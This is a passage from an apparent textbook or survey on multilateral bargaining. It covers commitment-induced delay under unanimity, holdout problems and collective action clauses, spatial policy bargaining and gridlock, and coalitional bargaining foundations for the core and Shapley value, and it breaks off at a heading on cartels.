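Suppose there are three parties, ρ is 0.5, δ is 0.9 and the rule is unanimity. In one equilibrium, each party commits to accept no less than 45.5 units. A party whose commitment fails will accept 27.3, the present value of waiting. If only one commitment holds, the party that made it gets 45.5 and the others get 27.3 each. If none holds, the proposer gets 45.5 and the others again get 27.3 each. But if two hold, the parties would need 45.5 + 45.5 + 27.3 = 118 units to agree, so they have to try again.

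No party gains by making a smaller demand. To make agreement possible when one other commitment holds, A would have to leave 45.5 for that party and 27.3 for the third. A would then get 27.3, no more than it can expect from waiting, and would lose its chance of getting 45.5. The same argument works for any number of parties and any ρ between 0 and 1, so an equilibrium with delay always exists under unanimity.

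In this equilibrium, agreement requires all commitments but one to fail, which becomes much less likely as parties are added. With the same ρ and δ, the formulas give:

| Parties | Chance of agreement in a round | Average rounds until agreement | Expected total, out of 100 | Lowest ρ at which immediate agreement is also an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 91 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 19% | 5.3 | 70 | 0.82 |
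| 7 | 6% | 16 | 40 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1% | 93 | 10 | 0.92 |

The losses are much smaller when commitments rarely hold. If ρ is 0.1, three parties agree in the first round 97% of the time, and ten parties 74% of the time.

The last column concerns a more cooperative equilibrium, in which three parties each commit to accept no less than a third. If B's commitment fails, B will accept 30 instead of 33.3, and the proposer normally keeps the difference. C may try to capture that 3.3 by demanding 36.7. C gains if it isn't the proposer and at least one other commitment fails, but loses 3.3 if both other commitments hold. The risk is worth taking when ρ is below 0.63. In a larger group, someone else's commitment is more likely to fail, so the temptation to demand more is greater. For a body with 27 members, like the EU, immediate agreement is an equilibrium only if commitments hold at least 97% of the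 time.

When ρ is below the threshold, every stationary equilibrium involves some risk of delay, so delay isn't just a failure to coordinate on a better one. An earlier version, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg 2023), releases the proposer from its own commitment. In that version, once a group is too large to agree immediately, the shortest delay possible in equilibrium gets longer as the group grows.

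### Why one fewer vote can end the delay

If the quota is even one vote short of unanimity, agreement is immediate, as in the model without commitments. The proposer can leave out the party with the highest demand, so each party has a reason to demand slightly less than the others. They undercut one another until nobody demands more than the value of waiting.

For example, with ten parties and δ = 0.9, the proposer under an all-but-one rule keeps 28 units, gives eight partners 9 each, and gives the remaining party nothing. Before the draw, each party expects 10 units under this rule, compared with less than one in the unanimity equilibrium with ρ = 0.5. Only a very risk-averse party would prefer unanimity here, even though the all-but-one rule might leave it with nothing.

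Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that EU governments might accept an all-but-one rule more readily than the existing qualified-majority rule, which can require as few as 55% of the member states. They cite a survey by Koenig in which diplomatic sources indicated that only six governments supported wider use of the existing rule.

The result is this abrupt only if the parties make their commitments separately. If two allied governments jointly committed to block any deal that did not satisfy both, the other parties could not pass a deal without them under an all-but-one rule. The quota would have to fall by another vote to restore the competition. The model also assumes that every delay is wasteful, but in the example with a growing budget, a lower quota did harm because it made agreement too easy.

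More frequent meetings might also help. If the time between rounds is very short, commitments seldom fail before the next vote, so an excessive demand gains little. Immediate agreement is then an equilibrium for any number of parties. Equilibria with delay also remain, but adding parties doesn't always lengthen the delay. In one such equilibrium, the parties agree as soon as any commitment fails, which tends to happen sooner in a larger group.

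Miettinen and Vanberg observe that the EU's difficulties in sensitive areas followed its 2004 enlargement, and that the Doha round failed after the WTO had grown. The timing fits their model, but it is weak evidence that public commitments caused the deadlock. New members also brought more varied interests, which could cause deadlock without any such commitments. A better test would compare how often governments make public commitments before votes that require unanimity and before votes that don't.

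### Sellers who want to be last

A single party can also hold up a project when there is no formal vote. Suppose a developer needs plots from three owners for a project worth 100 units, and the plots have no other use. The developer pays cash for each plot before negotiating for the next, and each pair of negotiators splits the remaining gain equally.

When only one plot is missing, the developer has already paid the other two owners, so the developer and the last owner divide the full 100 and each gets 50. In the second negotiation, the developer expects to get 50 from completing the project, so the second owner gets 25. By the same reasoning, the first owner gets 12.5, which leaves the developer with 12.5.

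In Chae and Kim's model, which gives the developer the same fraction, the first owner does best because the parties agree on shares of the final total. With cash payments, the last owner does best, so each owner would like to hold out and sell last. If the developer can approach them in any order, an owner may refuse an early offer of 12.5 in the hope of getting 50 later. Miettinen and Vanberg cite work by Cai (2000) and by Iaryczower and Oliveros (2019) in which bargaining with one party at a time can cause inefficient delay even though nobody has private information. The developer would be in a much stronger position if any two of the three plots were enough, because the owners would then have to compete.

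Private information makes unanimous agreement even harder to reach. Suppose a group is considering a project that costs 30 per member. Each member's value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only that member knows it. The average value is 50, well above the cost, but if everyone must agree to pay 30, each member accepts with probability 0.7. All members accept 34% of the time in a group of three, 3% of the time in a group of ten and less than 0.1% of the time in a group of 20.

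The group could charge people according to the values they report, but then members would have a reason to understate them. Understating is risky in a small group, where one low report may stop the project, but less so in a large group, where a single report hardly affects the decision. Mailath and Postlewaite proved in 1990 that the chance that the project goes ahead falls towards zero as the group grows, however the members negotiate. This holds if participation is voluntary, the payments must cover the cost, the cost rises in proportion to the group's size, and some members may value the project at less than their share.

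A majority vote with compulsory payments would avoid the problem here. About 70% of members would vote yes, so a large group would almost always approve the project. But the other 30% would have to pay more than the project was worth to them, which is the external cost Buchanan and Tullock meant.

### Collective action clauses

Governments that can't repay their debts face a holdout problem among their creditors. Suppose a government owes 1 million to each of 100 bondholders but can pay only 60 million in total. It offers each of them a new bond worth 600,000. If the offer fails and the government defaults, each bondholder will recover 300,000.

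A bondholder who refuses the offer keeps a legal claim to the full million. If the other 99 accept, the government may prefer to pay that one in full to avoid a long court case. But if 40 refuse and are all paid in full, only 20 million remains for the 60 who accepted, or about 333,000 each. Bondholders who expect many others to refuse will therefore be reluctant to accept, and the offer may fail even though it is worth twice as much as a default to every bondholder.

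A collective action clause is a term in the bond contract that lets a stated majority, often holders of 75% of the debt, change the payment terms for everyone. Once 75 of the 100 bondholders accept, the other 25 also get 600,000. A lone holdout can no longer gain anything, and blocking the offer takes at least 26 bondholders.

The protection is weaker when the debt consists of many separate bonds. If the 100 bondholders own ten different bonds, with ten holders each, and each bond has its own vote, three holders of the same bond can block the change for that bond. Some newer clauses therefore pool the votes across bonds, so that blocking the change again takes 26 holders.

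In the division games, a lower quota also allowed the proposer to give some parties nothing. A bond clause can prevent this by requiring the government to offer every bondholder the same terms. The majority then can't gain at the minority's expense, but it can still accept a low offer on everyone's behalf.

Equal terms are harder to define when creditors have different fallbacks. In a company bankruptcy, for instance, the creditors with the highest legal priority would get the most from liquidation, and a simple majority would be most tempted to leave them out. Miller and colleagues note that German law groups creditors by type of claim. A reorganisation plan needs a majority in every group, so a single creditor can't block it, but a whole group can.

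## Bargaining over policy positions

A proposer dividing money can pay some parties and leave out the rest. This doesn't work for a tax rate, a minimum wage or the site of an airport, because the result applies to everyone. With no private shares to offer, the proposer can win votes only by moving the policy itself. Parties near the middle are then the easiest to win over, since they need the smallest concession.

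Spatial models represent policy positions as points on a line or a plane. Each party has an ideal point and is worse off the further the policy is from it.

### Three parties on a line

Suppose A, B and C have ideal points at −1, 0 and 1. Each gets a payoff of 2 minus the distance between its ideal point and the policy they choose, and all get zero if they never agree. They bargain under the closed rule with equal chances of proposing, and a proposal needs two votes to pass.

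When B proposes, it chooses 0. A and C each pull the policy towards themselves as far as B will tolerate, to a distance a from 0. If B refuses, there is a two-thirds chance that A or C makes the next proposal, so B can expect 2 − 2a/3 one round later. It therefore accepts a proposal at distance a if

2 − a ≥ δ(2 − 2a/3).

A and C choose the largest distance that satisfies this, which is

a = 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ/3).

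With δ = 0.9, A and C propose −0.5 and 0.5. With δ = 0.99, their proposals are within about 0.06 of B's ideal point. If δ is below 0.75, B is so impatient that they can propose their own ideal points.

C could ask A for its vote instead, but would have to concede much more. A expects a payoff of 1 from a new draw, which is worth 0.9 now if δ is 0.9, so A would reject any policy to the right of 0.1.

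Patience nearly eliminates the proposer premium here. With δ = 0.99, C gets 1.06 when it proposes and 0.94 when A does, while B gets almost 2 no matter who proposes. In the three-member division game, by contrast, the proposer keeps at least two thirds of the money no matter how patient the others are.

B's strength depends on having some chance to propose. If that chance is p, and A and C share the rest equally, the distance becomes 2(1 − δ)/(1 − (1 − p)δ). When p is zero, B has nothing better to wait for, so A and C propose their own ideal points at any δ. They also do so when p is 1% and δ is 0.99.

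### Why patience leads to the median

B's ideal point is the median, with as many parties to its left as to its right. According to the median voter theorem, which Duncan Black developed in the mid-twentieth century, the median beats every other policy in a majority vote if each voter prefers policies closer to its own ideal point. The median is therefore the only policy in the core. The theorem doesn't explain how a committee would reach the median, since it includes no proposals or votes over time.

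Banks and Duggan (2000), in *A Bargaining Model of Collective Choice*, extended Baron and Ferejohn's model to policies with any number of dimensions. They proved that a stationary equilibrium always exists. In one dimension, the equilibrium outcomes coincide with the core if the parties are perfectly patient, and they approach the median as the discount factor δ approaches 1.

Stationarity matters much less in bargaining over policy positions than in division games, where history-dependent strategies can support almost any outcome. Cho and Duggan (2007), in *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, prove that as members become very patient, every policy that can pass in any pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibrium, stationary or not, approaches the median. Delay remains possible, but its effect on payoffs disappears.

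Bargaining over policy differs from dividing money in whom the parties can reward for rejecting a proposal. In a division game, they can promise the next round's money to any majority. In a policy game, suppose B's favourite policy is 0, A's is to the left and C's is to the right. If A proposes 0, B can't be offered anything better, so a majority would reject it only if both A and C could be rewarded. No single policy can do this, because A wants to move left and C wants to move right. A gamble over policies can't do it either, because a party that dislikes risk prefers a gamble to 0 only if the average outcome is on its side of 0.

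Cho and Duggan's proof uses the most extreme policies that could ever pass. Suppose these were −0.3 and 0.4. A and B both prefer −0.3 to 0.4, and 0.4 can pass only if at least one of them votes for it. But 0.4 is the worst policy that either could ever face, and a party that rejects it gets a chance to propose 0 itself. A patient party would therefore reject 0.4, so 0.4 can't pass. The same reasoning rules out any other pair of extremes that leaves a gap around the median.

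The hard part is showing that a proposal of 0 would pass. Cho and Duggan assume that members vote one after another, so later bargaining may reward or punish individual votes. Suppose five members, numbered from left to right, vote in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. The ideal point of member 3, the median, can fail even if member 3 votes for it. Member 4 may vote no despite preferring this policy to what would follow if it failed, because a yes vote would leave the decision to member 5, who might be rewarded for voting no with something member 4 likes even less. This can't happen if the votes alternate between the two sides. The theorem therefore requires that every order in which the median votes first has some chance of occurring.

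The theorem also requires that every member have some chance of proposing and that payoffs be strictly concave, meaning that each further step away from a party's ideal point reduces its payoff by more than the last. The payoffs in the example fall linearly with distance, so the theorem doesn't cover it. If they were 4 minus the squared distance, the theorem would apply, but convergence would be slower. With δ = 0.99, A and C would propose policies 0.34 from the median instead of 0.06, because B loses very little from a small departure from its ideal point.

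The voting procedure is a more serious limitation. Osborne (2025), in *Bargaining*, considers members who all vote on each proposal. Patient members again end up near the median if they learn only whether the proposal passed, but most policies remain possible if they can see how each person voted, even when nobody votes plainly against their own interest. A legislature with simultaneous recorded votes is therefore not guaranteed to end up near the median. The median is still the natural prediction, since the other outcomes require members to coordinate on rewards for particular votes.

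### Existing policies and larger quotas

If talks on a tax rate fail, the old rate continues, and some members may like it. Banks and Duggan allow for this in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making* (2003), where the status quo can be any policy.

In the three-party example, B gets zero without agreement, which is as bad for B as a status quo at distance 2. If the status quo is at distance d, the formula becomes a = d(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ/3). With δ = 0.9, A and C propose policies a quarter as far from the median as the status quo is. A status quo of 0.4 leads to proposals of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, so moderate existing policies lead to moderate new ones. A status quo at the median stays in place.

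Banks and Duggan suggest that if δ is a legislator's chance of re-election, a strong incumbency advantage should also produce moderate policies. That seems doubtful when legislators care about the policy itself, because it still affects them after they lose their seats.

A higher quota enlarges the core. Under unanimity, every policy from −1 to 1 is in the core of the example because any change would hurt A or C, so an existing policy in that range can't be changed. But if no policy is in place and all three want an agreement, they still have to choose one. Cardona and Ponsatí (2008), in *Bargaining one-dimensional policies and the efficiency of super majority rules*, show that when parties differ only in their ideal points, each quota has a unique stationary equilibrium. As the parties become more patient, the equilibrium proposals converge on a single policy.

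Unanimity can make proposals more moderate. C must now satisfy A as well as B, so with δ = 0.9 it can propose only 0.1 instead of 0.5. A and C still expect a payoff of 1 each, while B's expected payoff rises from 1.67 to 1.93. Cardona and Ponsatí prove that if ideal points are symmetrically spread and payoffs are strictly concave, every party prefers unanimity to any lower quota.

When positions are lopsided, the parties may disagree about which voting rule to use. If B's ideal point is −0.5 instead of 0, patient parties choose about −0.5 under majority rule but about −⅓ under unanimity, because A and B then need C's agreement. The total distance from the three ideal points is smaller under majority rule. These comparisons also leave out the delays that unanimity caused in the laboratory, because agreement is always immediate in this model.

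### Two or more dimensions

Suppose the parties must settle taxes and defence spending together. A policy is now a point on a plane, and a majority can usually find a change that all its members prefer, whatever the current policy. The core is then empty, as it is when three parties divide 100 units.

In a simple example, the three parties' ideal points are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides 8 units long. A party's payoff falls by 1 for each unit of distance between the policy and its ideal point, the parties are very patient, and any two can pass a policy. In one stationary equilibrium, the proposer chooses a partner by tossing a coin and proposes a point on the line between them, 3 units from its own ideal point and 5 from its partner's. The third party's ideal point is 7 units away. If the partner refuses, each party is equally likely to become the proposer, the partner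 or the excluded party in the next round. The partner therefore expects an average distance of 5 if it refuses, the same as the distance it is asked to accept.

The prediction is therefore a lottery over six policies, two on each side of the triangle. Greater patience doesn't make these policies converge, because there is no core policy for them to converge to. Who proposes, and to whom, determines the outcome. A single observed policy is weak evidence for or against this prediction, so a test needs many decisions and a record of who made each proposal.

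All three parties would prefer the centre of the triangle, about 4.6 units from each ideal point, to this lottery. Nobody proposes it, because a proposer can get a policy only 3 units from its own ideal point. But the centre helps to explain why they agree at once. When parties dislike risk, all of them will accept the average of the policies they expect, so a proposer can always find a policy that passes and is at least as good for itself as waiting. In the published version of their later model, *A General Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making* (2006), Banks and Duggan conclude that delay is possible among risk-averse legislators only if the status quo is in the core. They therefore expect immediate agreement when there are several dimensions and majority rule.

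Bargaining may not lead to the core even when the core isn't empty. In an example from Banks and Duggan (2003), five members have ideal points at the centre and four corners of a square. The centre is both the status quo and the only core policy. If losses grow with the fourth power of distance and δ is at least 0.75, there is an equilibrium in which every member proposes its own ideal point and the proposal passes. When a corner member proposes, the members at the two neighbouring corners vote yes because each fears that the member at the corner opposite its own will propose next. In another equilibrium, everyone proposes the centre.

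### Policies that no one can change

If all three parties in the triangle had a veto, every policy inside it would be stuck, because any change would take the policy further from at least one corner. The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory on this in 2002, predicting that policies will be more stable when veto players are further apart. Their number matters less on a single dimension. If two veto players have ideal points at −0.5 and 0.8, adding a third at 0.2 changes nothing, but adding one at 1 also protects every policy between 0.8 and 1.

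Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* applies similar reasoning to the United States Congress. In a simplified version, one chamber has 100 members whose ideal points are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the president is to the right of them all. To become law, a bill needs either 60 votes to end a filibuster and the president's signature, or 67 votes to override a veto.

The president will sign any bill that moves policy to the right, so such a bill needs 60 votes and must satisfy member 41. A bill that moves policy to the left needs 67 votes and must satisfy member 67. Policies between 41 and 67 can't be changed, and Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval. If current policy is 55, 52 members would prefer 50, but that is too few to override a veto.

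Policies outside the interval can change, though not always by as much as the median member would like. Suppose the median member, at about 50, makes the proposals. An existing policy of 30 moves to 50, but one of 35 moves only to 47, because member 41 would reject anything higher. Banks and Duggan show that the outcome is the same if the median member can keep proposing after a proposal fails, provided that losses grow with the square of distance.

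Krehbiel argues that the model explains two features of American lawmaking. Gridlock occurs even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, since a minority can still filibuster, and the bills that do pass usually have large bipartisan majorities. The large majorities are weaker evidence for the model, because spending on collective goods, vote buying and norms of universalism can also produce them.

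The pivotal politics model predicts that Congress will pass fewer laws when the gridlock interval is wider. Gray and Jenkins (2017) write in *Pivotal Politics and the Ideological Content of Landmark Laws* that this central prediction has lacked empirical support, despite the model's great influence.

The width of the interval may be the wrong thing to measure. If a left-wing president replaces the right-wing one in the example, the interval shifts from 41–67 to 34–60. Its width is the same, but policies between 60 and 67 can now change, so a burst of new laws should follow. If the old president had stayed, Congress might already have changed everything outside the interval and have little left to do. A good test therefore requires data on where existing policies lie, which is much harder to measure than members' positions. Counts of laws also include many that have little to do with left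 and right.

It can also be hard to tell who has a veto in practice. The British monarch has a formal veto but never uses it, and a small party in a coalition government may be able to bring the government down without having a formal veto. Senate filibusters were rarer before the 1970s, so assuming a 60-vote requirement probably exaggerates how much of earlier policy was stuck.

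## Bargaining models behind the cooperative solutions

The total earned in a joint venture depends on who takes part, unlike the fixed budget a legislature divides. Suppose three firms, A, B and C, can earn 1 from a project if all three join, 0.8 if any two do, and nothing alone. These figures are the game's characteristic function, but they don't show whether all three will join.

In the general coalition game, a proposer names a coalition that includes itself and a division of what that coalition can earn. The coalition forms only if every other member accepts; otherwise, there is a new proposal one round later. Once a coalition forms, its members leave with their shares, and the remaining parties bargain over what they can earn by themselves. In the example, a firm left alone earns nothing, so bargaining ends with the first agreement.

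### Why two firms leave out the third

Suppose each firm is equally likely to propose, δ is near 1, and strategies are stationary. In equilibrium, the proposer picks one partner at random. Each firm therefore expects a third of 0.8, or about 0.267, and accepts that amount. The proposer keeps 0.533. Adding the third firm would raise earnings by 0.2, but that firm would also demand 0.267, so the proposer leaves it out and the 0.2 is lost.

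All three firms would be better off sharing the full 1, for example with 0.58 for the proposer, 0.30 for its partner and 0.12 for the third firm. *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining* (Okada, 2000) explains why no firm proposes such a division. The third firm would refuse 0.12, because a refusal leads to a new draw in which it expects 0.267. The proposer would then also expect 0.267 instead of 0.533.

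Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, argues that parties can waste possible gains even when agreements bind and nobody has private information, because they still negotiate in their own interest. This contradicts a common reading of the Coase theorem, which holds that parties in these conditions will not waste gains.

The core is empty here, since satisfying every pair would take 1.2. The Shapley value is still one third each, whatever a pair can earn. Okada (2012), in *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games*, classifies the equilibria of all such three-party games. For very patient firms, the formulas give:

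| A pair can earn | What forms | Each firm expects | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | All three | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.70 | All three, two times in three; otherwise a pair | 0.300 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | A pair | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | A pair | 0.267 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | A pair | 0.300 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the third firm adds 0.3 to the value of a pair. If all three firms always joined, each would expect 0.333, so a proposer would gain by leaving one out. If only pairs formed, each would expect 0.233, so a proposer would gain by including the third. Proposers therefore sometimes include all three firms and sometimes only two, in proportions that make the price of including a firm exactly 0.3.

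Better opportunities for pairs can thus hurt everyone. When a pair's earnings rise from 0.60 to 0.75, each firm's expected payoff falls by a quarter. Greater patience also hurts the firms. When pairs earn 0.8, all three firms join if δ is 0.6 or less, because refusing an offer is then worth no more than the 0.2 that the third firm adds.

### Worth per member

The same comparison shows when everyone will agree at once. Suppose that n parties with equal chances of proposing always form the full coalition N, which earns v(N). Each expects v(N)/n. A proposer who forms a smaller coalition S, with s members, saves δv(N)/n on each of the n − s parties left out but gives up v(N) − v(S) in earnings. Leaving them out doesn't pay if

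v(N) − v(S) ≥ δ(n − s)v(N)/n.

As δ approaches 1, this becomes

v(S)/s ≤ v(N)/n.

No smaller coalition may have a higher worth per member than the full group. Equivalently, an equal division of v(N) must be in the core. The three firms do not meet this condition because a pair earns 0.4 per member and the full group only 0.333.

Okada (1996) established this condition for random proposers in *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers*. In *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining*, Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues (1993) had obtained the same condition for a procedure in which the first party to reject a proposal makes the next one.

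Patient parties will all agree at once only if no smaller group has a higher worth per member than the full group. This condition is harder to meet in a larger group if each extra partner adds less than the one before. With ten parties, the tenth must add at least a tenth of the total, or the other nine will have a higher worth per member without it.

### Who proposes after a refusal

The condition is the same under both procedures, but the divisions differ. If the party that refuses an offer proposes next, a partner can take over the proposer's position by refusing. So when pairs earn 0.8, two very patient firms get 0.4 each, instead of the 0.533 and 0.267 they would get with random proposers. When pairs earn 0.7, a pair always forms under this procedure, whereas random proposers would include all three firms two-thirds of the time.

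Chatterjee and colleagues also found that their procedure can cause delay. Ray gives an example with four parties. A can earn 50 with any one of the others, any two of B, C and D can earn 100, and no other coalition earns anything. If A approaches B, B can refuse and get about 50 by dealing with C or D, which is all that A and B could earn together. A therefore does better by making an offer that B will refuse. Once B has formed a coalition with C, for example, A and D can split 50 equally.

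Ray warns against taking this delay too seriously, since A makes a hopeless offer only because the rules don't let it pass its turn. But the delay shows why a weak party may want others to settle first.

Choosing proposers at random removes this kind of delay if the full coalition can earn at least as much as the parties could earn in separate groups. The parties' expected payoffs then can't add up to more than v(N), so a proposer can give everyone else the present value of waiting and still keep at least what waiting is worth to it. This argument fails when whoever refuses an offer proposes next. Even if A, B, C and D could sign one agreement for the 150 that two pairs can earn, B, C and D would each demand about 50, leaving A nothing.

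*Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining with Generalized Selection of Proposers* (Kawamori, 2006) treats the two procedures as extremes of a single model in which the chance of proposing next depends on who rejected the last offer. Real negotiators may not have settled how the next proposer is chosen before they start.

Letting the parties reopen an agreement can prevent waste. In Okada's 2000 model, the first deal stays in force as a fallback while everyone negotiates over a larger one, and the parties eventually earn the full total. But the division may become less equal. Suppose pairs earn 0.8 and the first deal must include at least two firms. A and B agree on 0.533 and 0.267 as before, then bargain with C over the remaining 0.2, of which each firm expects a third. A gets 0.6 in total, B gets 0.333 and C gets 0.067.

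When pairs earn only 0.6, all three players would agree immediately on nearly equal shares if they could not renegotiate. With renegotiation, A also has a reason to form a pair first. If A deals with B first, A can expect 0.533 in total and C only 0.133.

### Reaching the core

The cooperative solutions are easier to tell apart if the firms differ. Suppose A and B can still earn 0.8 together and all three can still earn 1, but a pair that includes C earns nothing. The core now contains every division of the 1 that gives A and B at least 0.8 between them, so C can get at most 0.2.

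With random proposers, C can't expect more than about 0.2 for long, because A and B would make a deal without it. Under Okada's formulas, when δ is 0.95, A and B leave C out in about 4% of negotiations, just often enough to keep the share C will accept at 0.2, the amount it adds by joining them. As δ approaches 1, this percentage falls to zero, and the expected payoffs of A, B and C approach 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

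Compte and Jehiel (2010), in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution*, define the solution as the division in the core with the largest product of payoffs. They prove that if an efficient stationary equilibrium exists as the parties become very patient, it must give this division. Okada finds that with three parties, a nonempty core is enough for the full coalition to form almost always. *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* shows that, in general, efficiency requires further conditions.

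In this solution, the 0.8 that A and B can earn without C sets a minimum for their combined share. If they could earn only 0.6, the minimum would have no effect, because equal thirds already give them 0.667. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, derive this treatment of threats from axioms, without modelling offers. They also extend the solution to games with an empty core by requiring that a coalition threatening to leave divide its own earnings in the same way.

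In the original example, where any pair can earn 0.8, a pair can then threaten only an equal split of 0.4 each. This rules out any division in which two firms each get less than 0.4, and the solution gives two firms 0.4 and the third 0.2. The solution assumes that all three firms will join, which does not hold in the random-proposer model.

A different procedure leads to the core as a whole. In the usual story behind the core, groups keep breaking up proposed deals until none can do better alone. *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core* (Reny, 1992) traces this story to Francis Edgeworth in 1881. The published version (Perry and Reny, 1994) turns it into explicit offers and counteroffers in continuous time, so there is always time to reject a division outside the core before it takes effect. For example, if someone proposes 0.35 each for A and B and 0.3 for C, A and B can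 still agree on 0.4 each before the first deal is final.

Perry and Reny's model relies on an idealised assumption about timing, that bargainers can always respond before others settle. In the random-proposer model, a responder can only accept or wait for the next round, and by then others may have settled. Perry and Reny's assumption may be reasonable for a slow merger negotiation under public scrutiny, but much less so when two parties can sign in private. Their model also doesn't help with the original example, where no division is in the core.

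### How marginal contributions appear

The Shapley value has more noncooperative foundations than the core does. In Faruk Gul's 1989 model, parties meet in random pairs, and one can offer to buy the other's resources and its place in later bargaining. If every meeting leads to a sale, expected payoffs approach the Shapley value as the time between meetings shrinks.

Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value* (1996) uses a simpler procedure. A randomly drawn proposer must offer all the parties still present a division, which takes effect only if they all accept. After a refusal, everyone stays with probability ρ, and with probability 1 − ρ the proposer drops out with nothing and the others continue. Driesen's hot-seat game relies on much the same risk, since a failed proposer may lose its place.

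Let aᵢ be the amount that party i expects while everyone is present. If i's proposal fails, the other parties expect their usual amounts with probability ρ, and with probability 1 − ρ they share v(N − i), the amount they can earn without i. The proposer has to offer them this much in total and keeps the rest:

v(N) − ρ(v(N) − aᵢ) − (1 − ρ)v(N − i) = ρaᵢ + (1 − ρ)[v(N) − v(N − i)].

The term in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to the full group. It appears because the others would lose exactly this amount if i dropped out. When someone else, j, proposes, i receives ρaᵢ plus 1 − ρ times what it would expect in the group without j. Averaging over the n possible proposers makes the terms with ρ cancel. What remains is

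aᵢ = (1/n)[i's marginal contribution + the sum of i's payoffs in the groups that lack one other party].

This is the Shapley value written recursively. If the n parties join in a random order, party i joins last with probability 1/n and receives its marginal contribution. Otherwise another party joins last, and i receives what it would get in the group without that party.

In the game where A and B can earn 0.8 as a pair and no other pair can earn anything, C's marginal contribution to the full group is 0.2. C would get nothing if A or B dropped out, so it expects a third of 0.2, or 0.067. A's marginal contribution is 1, because B and C earn nothing without A. A would get 0.4 if C dropped out and nothing if B did, so it expects (1 + 0.4)/3, or 0.467. B expects the same amount.

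In the original example, where any pair can earn 0.8, the same procedure gives each firm one third and wastes nothing, even though the core is empty. All three firms cooperate largely because two can't sign an agreement while the third is still bargaining, a rule that gives every remaining party a veto.

### How much such a foundation shows

Bergin and Duggan write in *An Implementation-theoretic Approach to Non-cooperative Foundations* that the goal of this literature is to provide "credible" models of negotiation whose outcomes agree with a cooperative solution. Agreement alone is a weak test, since a theorist who knows the desired outcome can look for rules that produce it. It matters more whether real bargainers might follow those rules and whether small changes to the rules would change the outcome.

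A strong argument for Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure is that they did not tailor it to a single kind of problem. It leads to the Nash bargaining solution when smaller groups can achieve nothing, and it extends to games where parties can't transfer payoffs as they would money. But the result depends on who bears the risk of a refusal. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2014), in *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values*, describe a variant in which a randomly chosen responder drops out instead of the proposer. Under this variant, the parties divide the total equally.

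The table compares the expected payoffs under three procedures in the game where only A and B can earn 0.8 as a pair. In the last two procedures, all parties present must agree, and delay alone does not reduce payoffs.

| Procedure | A and B, each | C | Corresponding solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random proposers choose the coalition, δ near 1 | 0.400 | 0.200 | Coalitional Nash solution |
| A rejected proposer may drop out | 0.467 | 0.067 | Shapley value |
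| A responder may drop out after a refusal | 0.333 | 0.333 | Equal division |

Even ordinary impatience changes the second row. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López show that, with three parties, average payoffs become a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division, with weight δ(1 − ρ)/(1 − δρ) on the Shapley value. If a round of delay reduces payoffs by 1% and a refusal carries a 1% risk of dropping out, the weight is about one half, and C expects 0.20 instead of 0.067. The weight depends on the relative size of these two percentages, even when both are small.

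Bargaining can lead to the Shapley value even when no party risks losing its place. Ju and Vidal-Puga, in *Decentralized multilateral bargaining*, list nine earlier procedures that lead to the value and note that such models commonly rely on parties splitting up or being shut out for good. In their own procedure, parties join or replace partial agreements in a random order, and nobody has to leave. If they fail to reach one agreement for everyone, talks either end with the partial agreements in force or start again. The expected payoffs are still the Shapley value, which makes the value less dependent on one odd rule. However, a negotiator would have to specify in advance how each possible coalition should divide its earnings.

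The bargaining procedure can completely determine which division in the core results. *Noncooperative selection of the core* (2002) matches each division in the core with its own random-proposer game, in which that division is the only stationary equilibrium payoff. In the example with A and B as the only productive pair, proposal chances of 45%, 45% and 10% lead to expected payoffs of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The result supports the core as a set of possible outcomes, but singling out one of them requires evidence about who gets to propose. This objection applies less to Montero's derivation of the nucleolus in voting games, where a range of proposal chances leads to the same payoffs.

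The condition on worth per member seems the most dependable finding, since it holds both when proposers are chosen at random and when whoever rejects an offer proposes next. A planner can use it to identify a large agreement that is likely to lose members even if everyone would gain from it. Predicting the exact shares requires much more evidence about the procedure. Both approaches below assume that a coalition's earnings don't depend on what outsiders do.

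| | Cooperative analysis | Noncooperative analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | What each coalition can earn | The same, plus who proposes, who must accept, what delay costs and what follows a refusal |
| Enforcement | Agreements bind, and the theory doesn't model how parties reach them | Agreements usually bind once made, but each offer and refusal must be in a party's own interest |
| Full cooperation | Usually assumed, so the main question is how to divide the total | A possible result that depends on the procedure and on what smaller coalitions can earn |
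| Delay | No prediction, because there is no sequence of offers | Depends on the rules: possible when the refuser proposes next, absent with random proposers under the conditions above |
| Exclusion | The core identifies coalitions that could do better alone, but not which will form | Predicts which coalitions can form and how often a party is left out |
| Three firms, any pair earning 0.8 | The core is empty, and the Shapley value is 0.333 each | With patient random proposers, a pair forms and each firm expects 0.267; if a rejected proposer may drop out, all three agree and expect 0.333 each |

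## Coalitions whose formation affects outsiders

A characteristic function gives each coalition one value, regardless of how the other parties organise themselves. This assumption is reasonable for three firms considering a joint project, but not for three firms that sell in the same market. If two of them merge and raise prices, the third gains without joining. A climate treaty also benefits countries that never sign it, while a military alliance can make its neighbours less safe.

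A partition function records how the formation of a coalition affects outsiders. It lists what each group earns under every coalition structure, which is a way of dividing the parties into groups. Party A alone can earn one amount when B and C work together and another when they work separately. Whether A should leave a coalition therefore depends on what it expects the others to do afterwards.

### A cartel among identical firms

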